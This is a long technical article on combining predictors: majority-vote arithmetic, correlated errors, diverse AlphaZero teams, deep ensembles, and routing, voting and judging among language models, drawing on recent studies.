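If one of three independent voters is right 80 per cent of the time and the other two only 60 per cent, the majority is right 74.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best voter alone. The two weaker voters change the result only when both disagree with the strong one. They rightly overrule it on 7.2 per cent of questions (0.2 × 0.6²) and wrongly overrule it on 12.8 per cent (0.8 × 0.4²). The majority would beat the strong voter only if the other two were each right more than two thirds of the time. A panel of independent 60 per cent voters needs 17 members to beat one 80 per cent voter.

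Real voters' errors are rarely independent. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed all 28 ways in which three voters can each get exactly six out of ten questions right. If the voters were independent, the majority would be right 64.8 per cent of the time. In the list, it is right anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent of the time. Here are four of the cases, with the disagreement worked out for yes-or-no questions:

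| All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Average disagreement between pairs | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

Each panel casts 18 correct votes in total. The best panel wastes none of them, because it has exactly two on every question it wins. The worst wastes six on questions where a single correct voter loses to the other two. This panel is more diverse than the panel of three identical voters but does worse. So combining different predictors by majority vote doesn't always help, even when every member is better than chance.

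The panels that score 80 and 40 per cent differ only in how often all three voters are right or wrong together. In both panels, each pair of voters is right together on four questions, wrong together on two, and split on four. A measure based only on pairs of voters therefore can't reliably predict the result of a vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten measures of diversity for voters whose answers are either right or wrong, and according to Wood and colleagues, none proved more successful than the others.

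*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority vote's error is at most twice the average error of its members, because at least half the votes must be wrong whenever the result is wrong. The vote's error also can't be lower than the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every member gets wrong, because voting can't correct those answers.

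### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation costs. Suppose N voters are each right with probability p. If they are independent, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. If every pair has the same error correlation r, the variance is larger, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out:

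p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

An independent panel has the same variance if its number of members is:

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten members with a correlation of 0.7 have an effective number of 10/7.3, so they are worth about 1.4 independent members. Adding more members with the same correlation hardly helps, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that for any positive correlation r, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.43. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand members are worth no more than ten independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates an effective number of about 2.2 for nine language models acting as judges.

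However, *Odds Law* (2026) makes clear that the formula matches how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. Two imaginary panels show the difference. In each, the members err independently within each type of question.

- On the first panel, every member is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 60 per cent of the time on the rest.
- On the second, every member is right 80 per cent of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the remaining tenth.

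Members of both panels are right 75 per cent of the time overall, and their errors have a correlation of 0.12, so neither panel can be worth more than 8.3 independent votes. As members are added, the first panel's majority accuracy approaches 100 per cent and the second's approaches 90. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates majority accuracy from the effective number of votes, which would give about 95 per cent for a very large panel of either kind. The second panel can't exceed 90 per cent because its members are more likely to be wrong than right on a tenth of the questions, and adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those questions. If members are better than chance on every type of question, correlation slows the improvement but doesn't stop it.

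Shared causes of error can severely limit the gain from adding members. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a model in which each member errs when a hidden score, partly shared by all members, falls too low. If the shared part accounts for 70 per cent of the variance and each member is right 80 per cent of the time, combining an unlimited number of members gives only about 84 per cent accuracy. Three independent members of the same quality reach 89.6 per cent.

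### General benefit for averages, conditional benefit for votes

These results support a general benefit from combining different predictors when an ensemble averages numerical predictions and is scored by squared error, or when it uses the matching combination rule for another score that decomposes exactly. But designers can rarely add diversity without changing the members' average error, and even a very diverse ensemble may have a higher error than its best member.

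Adding a predictor to a majority vote reduces error only if the predictor is right more often than wrong on the questions where its vote changes the outcome. Its accuracy on other questions doesn't matter, nor does how often it disagrees with the other predictors.

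## Training several systems to differ from one another

Separately trained networks of the same design differ by chance, but engineers can also train systems to differ by rewarding each one for being unlike the others. The systems are then no longer trained only to do the task well. Google DeepMind tried this approach with chess.

### A team of chess players in one network

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, the program runs many simulations, each following a promising line of play and using the network to evaluate the resulting position.

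Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, turned AlphaZero into a team of ten players that share one set of weights. The network receives the player's number as an extra input, so the same position can lead to different moves for different players. For each player i, the program keeps a list ψᵢ of how often each kind of piece stands on each square, plus castling rights. It finds the player j whose list is closest, at a distance d, and gives player i this reward for reaching a position with features φ:

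rᵢ = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

The last part is high if the pieces are where player i puts them more often than player j does. The researchers choose the target distance ℓ. When two players are closer than ℓ, each gets more reward for exaggerating its differences from the other. At ℓ the reward is zero, and beyond it the sign flips, which draws the players back together. Training combines this reward with the result of the game, except for player 0, which trains only to win. Unlike novelty search, the method stops rewarding difference beyond a set distance.

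The players developed different habits, such as when they castled and where they put their bishops. The team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position across 3,233 standard openings when it used the same amount of search as in training. The average fell to 1.65 with 250 times as much search, and to 1.26 with a single simulation.

To solve a puzzle, every player searches separately, and a rule then picks one of them without seeing the solution. The main rule considers the players whose estimates of the result are close to the highest and takes the lowest of these, as a guard against overoptimism. Zahavy and colleagues also report oracle selection, which counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it. These are the percentages solved with 100 million simulations per search:

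| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Chosen player | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088 puzzles) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

AlphaZero played as many training games as the whole team, but the team ran ten searches per puzzle and AlphaZero ran one. On Hard Talkchess, player 0 alone accounts for about 2 points of the team's lead, and choosing among players adds another 9. To test whether extra attempts explain the gain from choosing among players, the researchers let player 0 of a smaller team search the Lichess puzzles several times with different random choices. Different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of searches, at every team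 size and search length, so the differences between players helped. A single longer search is another fair comparison, since the players also solved more puzzles when they searched for longer.

Differences that arose by chance also helped. Choosing among three separately trained copies of AlphaZero solved more puzzles than using one copy. Three diverse teams solved even more, but they seem to have had 15 players to choose from instead of three.

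People wrote many of these puzzles to confuse chess programs, so the positions rarely occur in AlphaZero's own games. When Zahavy and colleagues had a smaller AlphaZero start half its practice games from puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, its score on the Penrose set rose from 4 to 96 per cent. This worked far better than using varied players, which makes it more likely that one of them has relevant experience.

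### What 50 Elo is worth

In matches against AlphaZero, the team had an advantage of 50 Elo. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of D points corresponds to an expected score of:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 50 this gives 57 per cent, or about 57 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. Player 0 alone scored 54.25 per cent, which is equivalent to a 30 Elo advantage. So about three fifths of the advantage came from the best single player, and the rest came from choosing a player for each opening.

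Zahavy and colleagues chose players differently here than in the puzzles. They played games from 74 lopsided openings, from both sides, with 500 random seeds. For each game, they picked the player with the best record in the other games from that opening. Only one player had to search during a game, but the choice relied on hundreds of other games against the same opponent. A fairer comparison would be with a group of separately trained AlphaZeros, with the player for each game picked in the same way.

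It's also unclear how much of player 0's 30 Elo lead comes from diversity. Player 0 earned no reward for being different, but it shared its weights with nine players that did, so it may have benefited from their more varied games. All ten players beat AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo, which fits this explanation. But the researchers had the resources for only one full-size training run of each system, and they report no matches for a team trained without the diversity reward. Some of the lead could come from luck or from sharing a network and opponents. In another test on the puzzles, with 1 million simulations, player 0 beat AlphaZero on only two of the five sets and tied on one.

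### Copies that differ by chance

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks, usually of the same design. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that random starting weights and a random order of examples usually make the networks different enough for the average to beat every member, which Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan helped to establish in 2019. According to *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), the leading explanation is that separate runs produce networks that differ in what they compute as well as in their weights. Different weights alone would not be enough, since shuffling the neurons in a layer changes the order of the weights but not the output.

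This difference depends on how long the networks train apart. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, let pairs of small language models share the first part of their training and then separated them. They measured the spread, the amount by which the combined prediction beats the average member. If the models share a fraction s of their training, the share of the spread that they lose compared with fully separate models is roughly:

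0.857 × s^0.445

Sharing half the training therefore loses about 63 per cent of the spread. Freezing the shared model and training only small additions to it takes less compute, but reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. Variants made with little compute from one finished model are therefore a poor substitute for models trained separately from the start.

### One larger network instead

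Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared the averaged predictions of four image-recognition networks with those of one wider network that performed about as well. Both improved on a single small network largely on the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81. The ensembles they tested were also not unusually robust, since their accuracy on unfamiliar images was what one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar ones, even when the members had different architectures.

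That comparison matched the systems on performance but not on computation. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles performed as well as large single models with less computation. But in the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, a single larger network usually did better than an ensemble. For example, an ensemble of three networks with 21.4 million parameters each had a loss of 0.839 per byte. A single network of 50.7 million parameters, trained on the same amount of data, had a loss of about 0.813, although it was smaller than the three together.

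The gap generally shrank as the models grew. In one family, a tenfold increase in size cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 44 per cent but the spread by only 31 per cent. If these trends continue, averaging will eventually help more than using a larger network. For pairs in this family, the predicted crossover at equal training compute is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. For another family, trained on a fixed amount of data, it is between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion. The ranges are wide because the predictions depend on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which nobody knows exactly.

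Whether a pair of networks beats a single one also depends on what is held equal. A pair with 371 million parameters each beat a single network with 759 million when all three had trained on the same amount of text. But the pair only tied with a network of 598 million parameters that trained on more text, using the same total computation as the pair.

The case for ensembles is stronger when text is scarce, because a large network trained repeatedly on the same text starts to overfit. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) estimates that, above a certain amount of computation, it is best to train at least two models. Doubling the amount of text raises that threshold by a factor of about 3.7. But *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) shows that such results can depend on which single networks the ensembles are compared with. In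 its small-scale experiments, ensembles did better than single networks at larger amounts of computation, but when the comparison included single networks up to 16 times wider, the widest did better than the ensembles.

Many ensembles also beat single models with the same budget on specialised material. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on music notation, chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, where the spread was sometimes several times higher than on ordinary web text.

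### Rewarding disagreement

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of image classifiers with an added reward for disagreement. The reward improved 73 per cent of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61 per cent worse and had no significant effect on another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, accuracy fell from 71.5 per cent without the reward to 70.2 per cent with a strong one. Penalising disagreement left 74 per cent of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

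The likely reason is that strong networks are already right about most images. Suppose four networks each give the correct label a probability of 98 per cent. They can disagree more only if at least one lowers that probability. If one drops to 70 per cent, the average falls to 91. Now suppose there are two possible labels, and four weak networks each give the correct one only 40 per cent, so the ensemble is wrong. If one network rises to 90 per cent, the average becomes 52.5 and the ensemble is right. If its probability falls instead, the ensemble is still wrong.

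A reward for disagreement would therefore be useful if it affected only the mistakes, but no one can know during training which answers on new images will be wrong. An ensemble that is right 95 per cent of the time has 19 correct answers that the reward could disturb for every mistake it could fix. Abe and colleagues found that the reward increased disagreement mostly on predictions that an ordinary ensemble got right. They also found that the reward can help large networks that predict numbers, as this explanation would suggest, because estimates that are too high and too low can cancel.

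Later evidence complicates the division into weak and strong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took pairs of small language models that had shared most of their training and rewarded one member for differing from the other. For the smallest models, the losses were as follows, in bits per byte:

| Pair | Members' average loss | Spread | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
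| Shared training, moderate reward | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Shared training, strong reward | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Separate from the start, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

A strong reward for disagreement nearly tripled the spread among the members but made each of them worse, which offset 93 to 106 per cent of the added spread across four model sizes. Training the members separately from the start produced more difference without harming them, though it took more computation. The largest of these models had only 51 million parameters, so using small members is not enough to make forced disagreement worthwhile.

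### Different designs and training methods

Engineers can also get variety without rewarding disagreement, by combining networks with different architectures or training methods. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 four-member ensembles from a pool of 304 image classifiers, choosing members of similar quality for each mixed ensemble. When the average member was equally good, mixed ensembles generally performed slightly better than ensembles of one design. They cite earlier work by Gontijo-Lopes and others that also found only marginal accuracy gains from such mixtures.

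Using more accurate members improved the ensembles much more than varying how they were trained. The best networks made very similar predictions whatever their design, yet ensembles of them easily beat more varied ensembles of weaker networks. For decision trees, by contrast, the best ensembles were the most diverse. Different training methods reduce shared errors somewhat, but when choosing among strong image classifiers, it is usually better to consider accuracy before diversity.

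### Why the chess players could afford to differ

The chess team seems to be an exception, since its players were strong and were trained to differ. But they were rewarded for putting pieces on different squares, not for disagreeing about who was winning. Two players can choose different moves without either making a mistake, because a chess position often has several good moves, whereas a picture of a cat has one correct label. The reward also disappeared once the players differed enough.

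The team also used a selection rule to choose one player's move instead of averaging them all. A player's bad idea does no harm if the rule rejects it, whereas every player's error affects an average. The team's results therefore depend on how well the rule chooses. For 84.2 per cent of the Hard Talkchess puzzles, at least one player found the solution, but the rule picked a successful player for only 77.6 per cent.

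## Combining different language models

A group of language models needs a way to turn several answers into one, just as the chess team needed a rule for turning ten players' ideas into one move. Four methods are common.

- Routing: a program reads the question and sends it to the model that seems most likely to get it right. Only that model answers, so routing is cheap.
- Voting: every model answers, and the most common answer wins. If the answers are free text, a program first has to decide which of them mean the same thing.
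- Judging: every model answers, and a language model picks the best answer.
- Mixture-of-agents: every model answers, and a language model called the aggregator reads all the answers and writes a new one.

Routing, voting and judging always return an answer that one of the models gave. Mixture-of-agents can return an answer that none of them gave.

### Six models, or one model six times

Early work on mixture-of-agents recommended using different models. Li and colleagues tested this advice by comparing mixed models with Self-MoA, a variant in which all the answers come from the single best model. Those answers still differ somewhat, because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

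Their main comparison used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a system's responses to real-world instructions with reference responses. The score is the percentage of comparisons the system wins, adjusted for response length. Both methods used the same aggregator to merge six responses per instruction.

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of the six models, alone | 53.1 |
| Other five models, alone (average) | 34.1 |
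| One response from each of the six | 59.1 |
| Six responses from the best model | 65.7 |

Merging responses from different models beat the best of those models by 6 points, but merging six responses from the best model alone helped twice as much. This is weak evidence against variety, because the five other models were much worse. Li and colleagues mention that the original mixture-of-agents developers got a different result from a similar test with one model, and suspect that the test used a weaker model.

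In another experiment, Li and colleagues used three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers on a benchmark for each subject. On every benchmark, six answers from that subject's specialist beat all 13 mixtures, by 0.1 points on general knowledge, 3.8 on code and 0.8 on mathematics.

Merging could also lower scores. On the mathematics benchmark, a single answer from the mathematics model scored 69.6 per cent, higher than any of the mixtures. When the general model merged six of the mathematics model's answers, the score was 68.4 per cent. The general model scored only 53.8 per cent on its own, so it probably spoiled some correct answers.

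Li and colleagues then combined the three benchmarks into one task, without telling the system which benchmark a question came from. This should favour mixtures, since each model is best at a third of the questions. Six answers from the code model, the best model on average, scored 59.69 per cent. Only two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

When the system was given each question's benchmark and took all six answers from the right specialist, it scored 62.73 per cent. Li and colleagues count this as Self-MoA because each question goes to one model. But the system as a whole uses three models and works like a perfect router between subjects. The specialists' different strengths therefore added about 3 points when each question went to the right one, but at most 0.35 points when their answers were merged.

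On the general-knowledge benchmark, a Llama model and a Qwen model were almost equally accurate alone, scoring 66.4 and 66.2 per cent. When the Qwen model merged three answers from each, the score rose to 70.7 per cent. Six answers from the Qwen model gave 69.0 per cent, and six from the Llama model gave 71.3. The mixture beat the average of the two single-model versions but not the better one. Models with the same accuracy can evidently differ in how useful their answers are to an aggregator.

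Li and colleagues still found a benefit from diversity after accounting for quality. They measured the quality of about 70 mixtures by the members' average accuracy, and their diversity by the Vendi score of the answers. Depending on the benchmark, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in diversity with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Some of this diversity came from varying how randomly each model chose its words rather than from using different models.

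### Two different agents against sixteen alike

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, are much more optimistic about mixing models. They tested groups of up to 16 agents on seven benchmarks. An agent here is a language model plus its instructions, which may include a persona such as an expert mathematician. The agents used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and either voted or debated for four rounds. These are the results for voting:

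| Agents | Number needed to match 16 identical agents | Accuracy with that number | Best accuracy with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Two agents with different models and personas did slightly better than sixteen identical ones, and the same was true for debate. Personas raised the best result by only half a point when all the agents used the same model, but by more than 5 points when they used different models.

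Yang and colleagues explain the results in terms of effective channels, meaning the number of non-redundant sources of evidence among the agents' outputs. Two agents that reason in almost the same way count as one channel, and two that reason along really different lines count as two. In their mathematical model, finding the answer takes many separate pieces of evidence, and each channel has the same chance α of revealing any given piece. After K channels, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is, on average, at most:

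(1 − α)^K

If α is 0.3, each channel removes at least 30 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, so at most 70 per cent is left after one channel, 49 per cent after two, 24 per cent after four and 6 per cent after eight. Sixteen agents that all reason alike might provide little more than one channel, so two agents that reason differently could guarantee a larger reduction in uncertainty.

However, the formula gives only the minimum that a group will learn, so a group with a higher minimum may still learn less than another group. For example, a group guaranteed to remove 30 per cent of the uncertainty may remove 80 per cent, while one guaranteed to remove 51 per cent may remove only 51 per cent. Yang and colleagues' theorem about varied and uniform groups compares only these minimums. It also concerns the information in the agents' outputs, and a vote can discard good information if only a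 minority of agents have it.

Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels from embeddings of the agents' outputs, because an exact count would require the correct answers. Their estimate, K*, is the same as the Vendi score. It rose along with accuracy in most of their tests, but it seems to miss much of what different models contribute. When agents voted on a benchmark of science questions, giving them different personas raised K* by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while using different models raised K* by only 0.04 but accuracy by 2.5 points.

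Yang and colleagues also compared varied groups with an easier baseline than Li and colleagues did. Their score for identical agents is the average of three groups, each using a different model. If those groups scored 55, 65 and 75 per cent, a mixture that scored 70 would beat the average but do worse than a group using only the best model. Their main result therefore shows that mixing the models is better than picking one of the three at random, which is useful if nobody knows which is best.

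They also ran a smaller test with commercial models, but its results are hard to interpret. On a set of formal logic questions, identical copies of GPT-5-mini scored between 0 and 6 per cent, and varying the prompts raised this to between 35 and 55 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the identical copies were probably failing for some reason unrelated to variety, such as giving answers in a format that the grading program could not read.

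### A limit on what selection can gain

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, works out how much any method of choosing among answers could gain. The all-wrong rate, β, limits routing and judging just as it limits voting, because they too can only return an answer that one of the models gave:

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

Oracle selection reaches this limit exactly. Its gain over the best single model is the share of questions the best model gets wrong, minus β.

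The paper's subtitle also applies the limit to mixture-of-agents, but the proof does not cover an aggregator that writes its own answer. If one model sets up the right equation and another solves the wrong equation without error, an aggregator might combine their work into a correct solution that neither model gave.

Chen gathered answers from 67 models by 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. Some of the tests used only part of the pool:

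| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Competitive programming | Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| All-wrong rate | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Oracle selection | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

The all-wrong rates are rough estimates, because they come from only 17 questions in mathematics and five in programming. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 3.0 to 8.1 per cent for mathematics and 2.6 to 17.6 per cent for programming. A question with a faulty answer key would also count as a failure by every model. In programming, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems for which the grading program accepted a known correct solution.

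The science result depends heavily on the multiple-choice format. Chen gave 18 models 79 of the same questions without the options and had a panel of five language models grade the answers. All 18 models failed the same ten questions, or 12.7 per cent. That share falls to 3.8 per cent if one judge's approval is enough to count an answer as correct, and rises to 24.1 per cent if all five judges must approve.

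Guessing probably accounts for much of the difference. If 18 models guess independently among four options, all of them will miss only 0.6 per cent of the time. Oracle selection counts a lucky guess as a success, although no real selector could tell it from an unlucky one. Chen treats the whole 15.4-point gap in science as disagreement that a good enough router could resolve, but no router could exploit any part of it that is due to luck.

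The limit can still help developers avoid building a useless system. On MATH-500, for example, the low end of the confidence interval for β is 3.0 per cent, so no selection method is likely to beat the best model by more than 13.4 points. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 per cent and oracle selection scored 96.7, so even a perfect selector would gain only 4.4 points, which may not justify running many models.

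### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Researchers more often report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, averaged over all pairs. With three or more models, no such figure can reveal the all-wrong rate. Suppose three models each get four of eight questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on exactly two questions. Every pair then looks independent, with a correlation of zero. But the errors can still fall in quite different ways:

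| Questions that no model gets wrong | One model gets wrong | Two get wrong | All three get wrong | Oracle selection | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

The rate at which all three models are wrong together is 0 in the top row, 1/8 in the middle row, where the models are fully independent, and 1/4 in the bottom row. Chen uses the top and bottom rows to prove that pairwise figures cannot determine this rate.

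The table also illustrates that a high limit may be of little use. The models in the top row could answer every question under oracle selection, but they do worst in a vote because on six questions the one correct model is outnumbered. The models in the bottom row have the lowest limit, and a simple vote reaches it.

In practice, pairwise figures tend to make large pools look better than they are, because some questions are hard for every model. Suppose that 5 per cent of questions defeat all models, and that each model independently gets 20 per cent of the others wrong. The all-wrong rate for m models is then:

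0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m

This gives 8.8 per cent for two models and 5.8 per cent for three, but the rate never falls below 5 per cent. A standard statistical model that uses only the language models' error rates and pairwise correlations would predict a rate that keeps falling towards zero. On MATH-500, such a model predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1 per cent, but the real rate was 5.2 per cent. The prediction was accurate for pools of two and got worse as Chen added models.

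### Possible gains and achieved gains

Real selectors have mostly achieved little of the gain possible with oracle selection. Chen tested four routers on the 15-model pool with the easier benchmarks. One, a simple statistical model that learned from the words in each question, scored 90.6 per cent on new questions, compared with 90.1 for the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Two more elaborate learned routers did worse than the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, received a short description of every model's strengths and sent every question to the model that was best overall.

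Chen concludes that the wording of a question carries little information about which model will answer it correctly. But Chen trained the routers on fewer than 500 questions, and they could have gained at most 4.4 points. Chen did not train routers on the 67-model pool, where the possible gains were larger.

Voting among models of unequal ability did worse than routing. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower on the easier questions and 10 points lower on a harder set, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

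Mixing did help when the models were closer in quality. Chen took six models that scored between 74 and 86.5 per cent on the harder set and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between answers from the same model. With three answers per vote, the different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher, and they stayed ahead in all 60 ways of dividing up the sampled answers. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Chen says the evidence supports the benefit of diversity in one setting but does not establish it, which seems right.

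Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, ran a broader test of real selectors. They had 23 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, answer every question in three difficult science benchmarks five times. They then formed pools of up to 20 models in eight ways, such as by accuracy, size or diversity of errors, and tried routing, voting and judging on each pool.

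They used demanding baselines. They compared a mixed pool's vote with a vote among five answers from the pool's best model, and made the same comparison with a judge choosing the answer. Repeated answers from one model helped considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, the best single-model score rose from 29.4 per cent for one answer to 32.2 per cent for a vote among five and 36.5 per cent when a judge chose among five.

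Adding models to a pool nearly always worsened its performance relative to its best member. Most of the larger pools did worse than that member alone, even though they had more answers to choose from and used more computation. The decline was steeper for voting and judging than for routing. The few improvements were small, such as about 2 points for judging among the most accurate models on one benchmark.

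Oracle selection shows the opposite trend because adding a model can never lower its score. A large pool can therefore score well even if its models are weak. Twenty models that each get 10 per cent of questions right, with independent errors, would score 88 per cent under oracle selection, but picking one of their answers at random would give the right one only 10 per cent of the time. A mixed pool's oracle score means little unless researchers compare it with the score for repeated answers from one model. In *FindStatBench*, five samples from one mid-tier model raised the score about as much as eleven different models did.

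### Which models to put in the pool

Marjanović and colleagues found that pools of models from a single family did best relative to their best member, although in most cases they still did worse than that member. The Gemma 4 pool was the most successful, but its advantage may not come from the shared family. It contained only two models, which were similar in size (26 and 31 billion parameters), whereas every mixed pool had at least three. A fair test of the family effect would compare the Gemma pool with pairs of equally good models from different families.

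Selecting models for difference, however, tended to bring in weak ones. When Marjanović and colleagues selected models that got different questions right, the first three were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, a chemistry model with 8 billion and a Qwen model with 2 billion. The two small models differed from the others partly because they got so much wrong. Such pools did relatively well with a router, which can learn to ignore weak models, but badly in votes, where every model's answer counts.

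A model's advertised speciality was not a reliable guide to choosing a team either. Two of the models were physics and chemistry specialists that shared a base model with the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. The general model did better than both, even on physics and chemistry questions. The specialists solved some questions that it missed, but these were spread fairly evenly over all subjects.

The method of combining answers may also have limited the mixed pools' performance. To count votes on free-text answers, Marjanović and colleagues grouped answers with similar embeddings. With looser grouping, some pools of accurate models gained slightly on one benchmark. Their judge was only the second-best model in the pool, and they suggest that a stronger one might make better use of varied answers.

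### When a mixture beats its best member

Yang and colleagues disagree with Marjanović and colleagues partly because the two groups measured success differently. Yang and colleagues mixed up to three models of similar size and compared the result with the models' average. Marjanović and colleagues mixed models of very different strength and compared the result with the best one. Because the tests differ in these ways, both sets of results can be right.

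Let s be the share of answerable questions, those that at least one model gets right, on which the selector picks a correct answer. The system's accuracy is then:

(1 − β) × s

On MATH-500, the best model scores 83.6 per cent, while oracle selection could reach 94.8 per cent. Always trusting the best model therefore succeeds on 88.2 per cent of answerable questions (s = 88.2 per cent), and a selector gains only if its s is higher. Adding a model can lower the all-wrong rate, β, but also lower s. For example, a pool with β = 10 per cent and s = 95 per cent has an accuracy of 85.5 per cent. If more models cut β to 7 per cent but reduce s to 90 per cent, accuracy falls to 83.7 per cent.

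How s changes depends a lot on whether the models are of similar quality. When a much weaker model disagrees with a strong one, the strong one is usually right, so a selector needs good evidence to choose the weak model's answer. The models don't have to be equally good, though. Chen's six models differed by up to 12.5 points, and votes among them still beat repeated answers from the best one.

The models also need to fail on different questions, because adding a second model that makes the same mistakes does not change β. Shared mistakes may be why combining Li and colleagues' equally accurate Llama and Qwen models gained nothing over using the better one alone. This is only a guess, because they did not report how much the two models' errors overlapped.

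Recognising the right answer is often the hardest part. If a program can run the code or check the proof, s can come close to 100 per cent, and almost any new correct answer is a gain. Different models can then add much more, as they did when they filled an archive of Core War programs that the game itself scored. Open science questions have no such check, so a judge has to pick the right answer with abilities much like those of the models it is judging.

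A fair comparison must also hold cost equal, and using the same number of answers doesn't guarantee that. Chen lists June 2026 prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.40 for GPT-5-nano, so one Opus answer cost as much as about 62 GPT-5-nano answers of the same length. A mixture of cheap models might therefore be worth using even if it only matches an expensive model, while a mixture that includes the expensive model has to beat that model by enough to justify the cost of the others.

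Models of unequal accuracy can be combined to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes on the questions it seems unsure about. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and used the agreement among its answers to decide which questions to send to Opus. On new questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than sending Opus a random selection for the same budget. The two models were 17 points apart in accuracy, which would have made them a poor pair for a vote.

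## How alike today's models are

A second model can correct the first only where the two fail on different questions. Using models from several companies provides some of these differences, but fewer than the number of companies suggests, even though each company trains its own separately.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the largest measurement of how alike models are. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and one called HELM, run at Stanford. For each pair of models, it counts how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. This keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

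| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average rate of matching wrong answers | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

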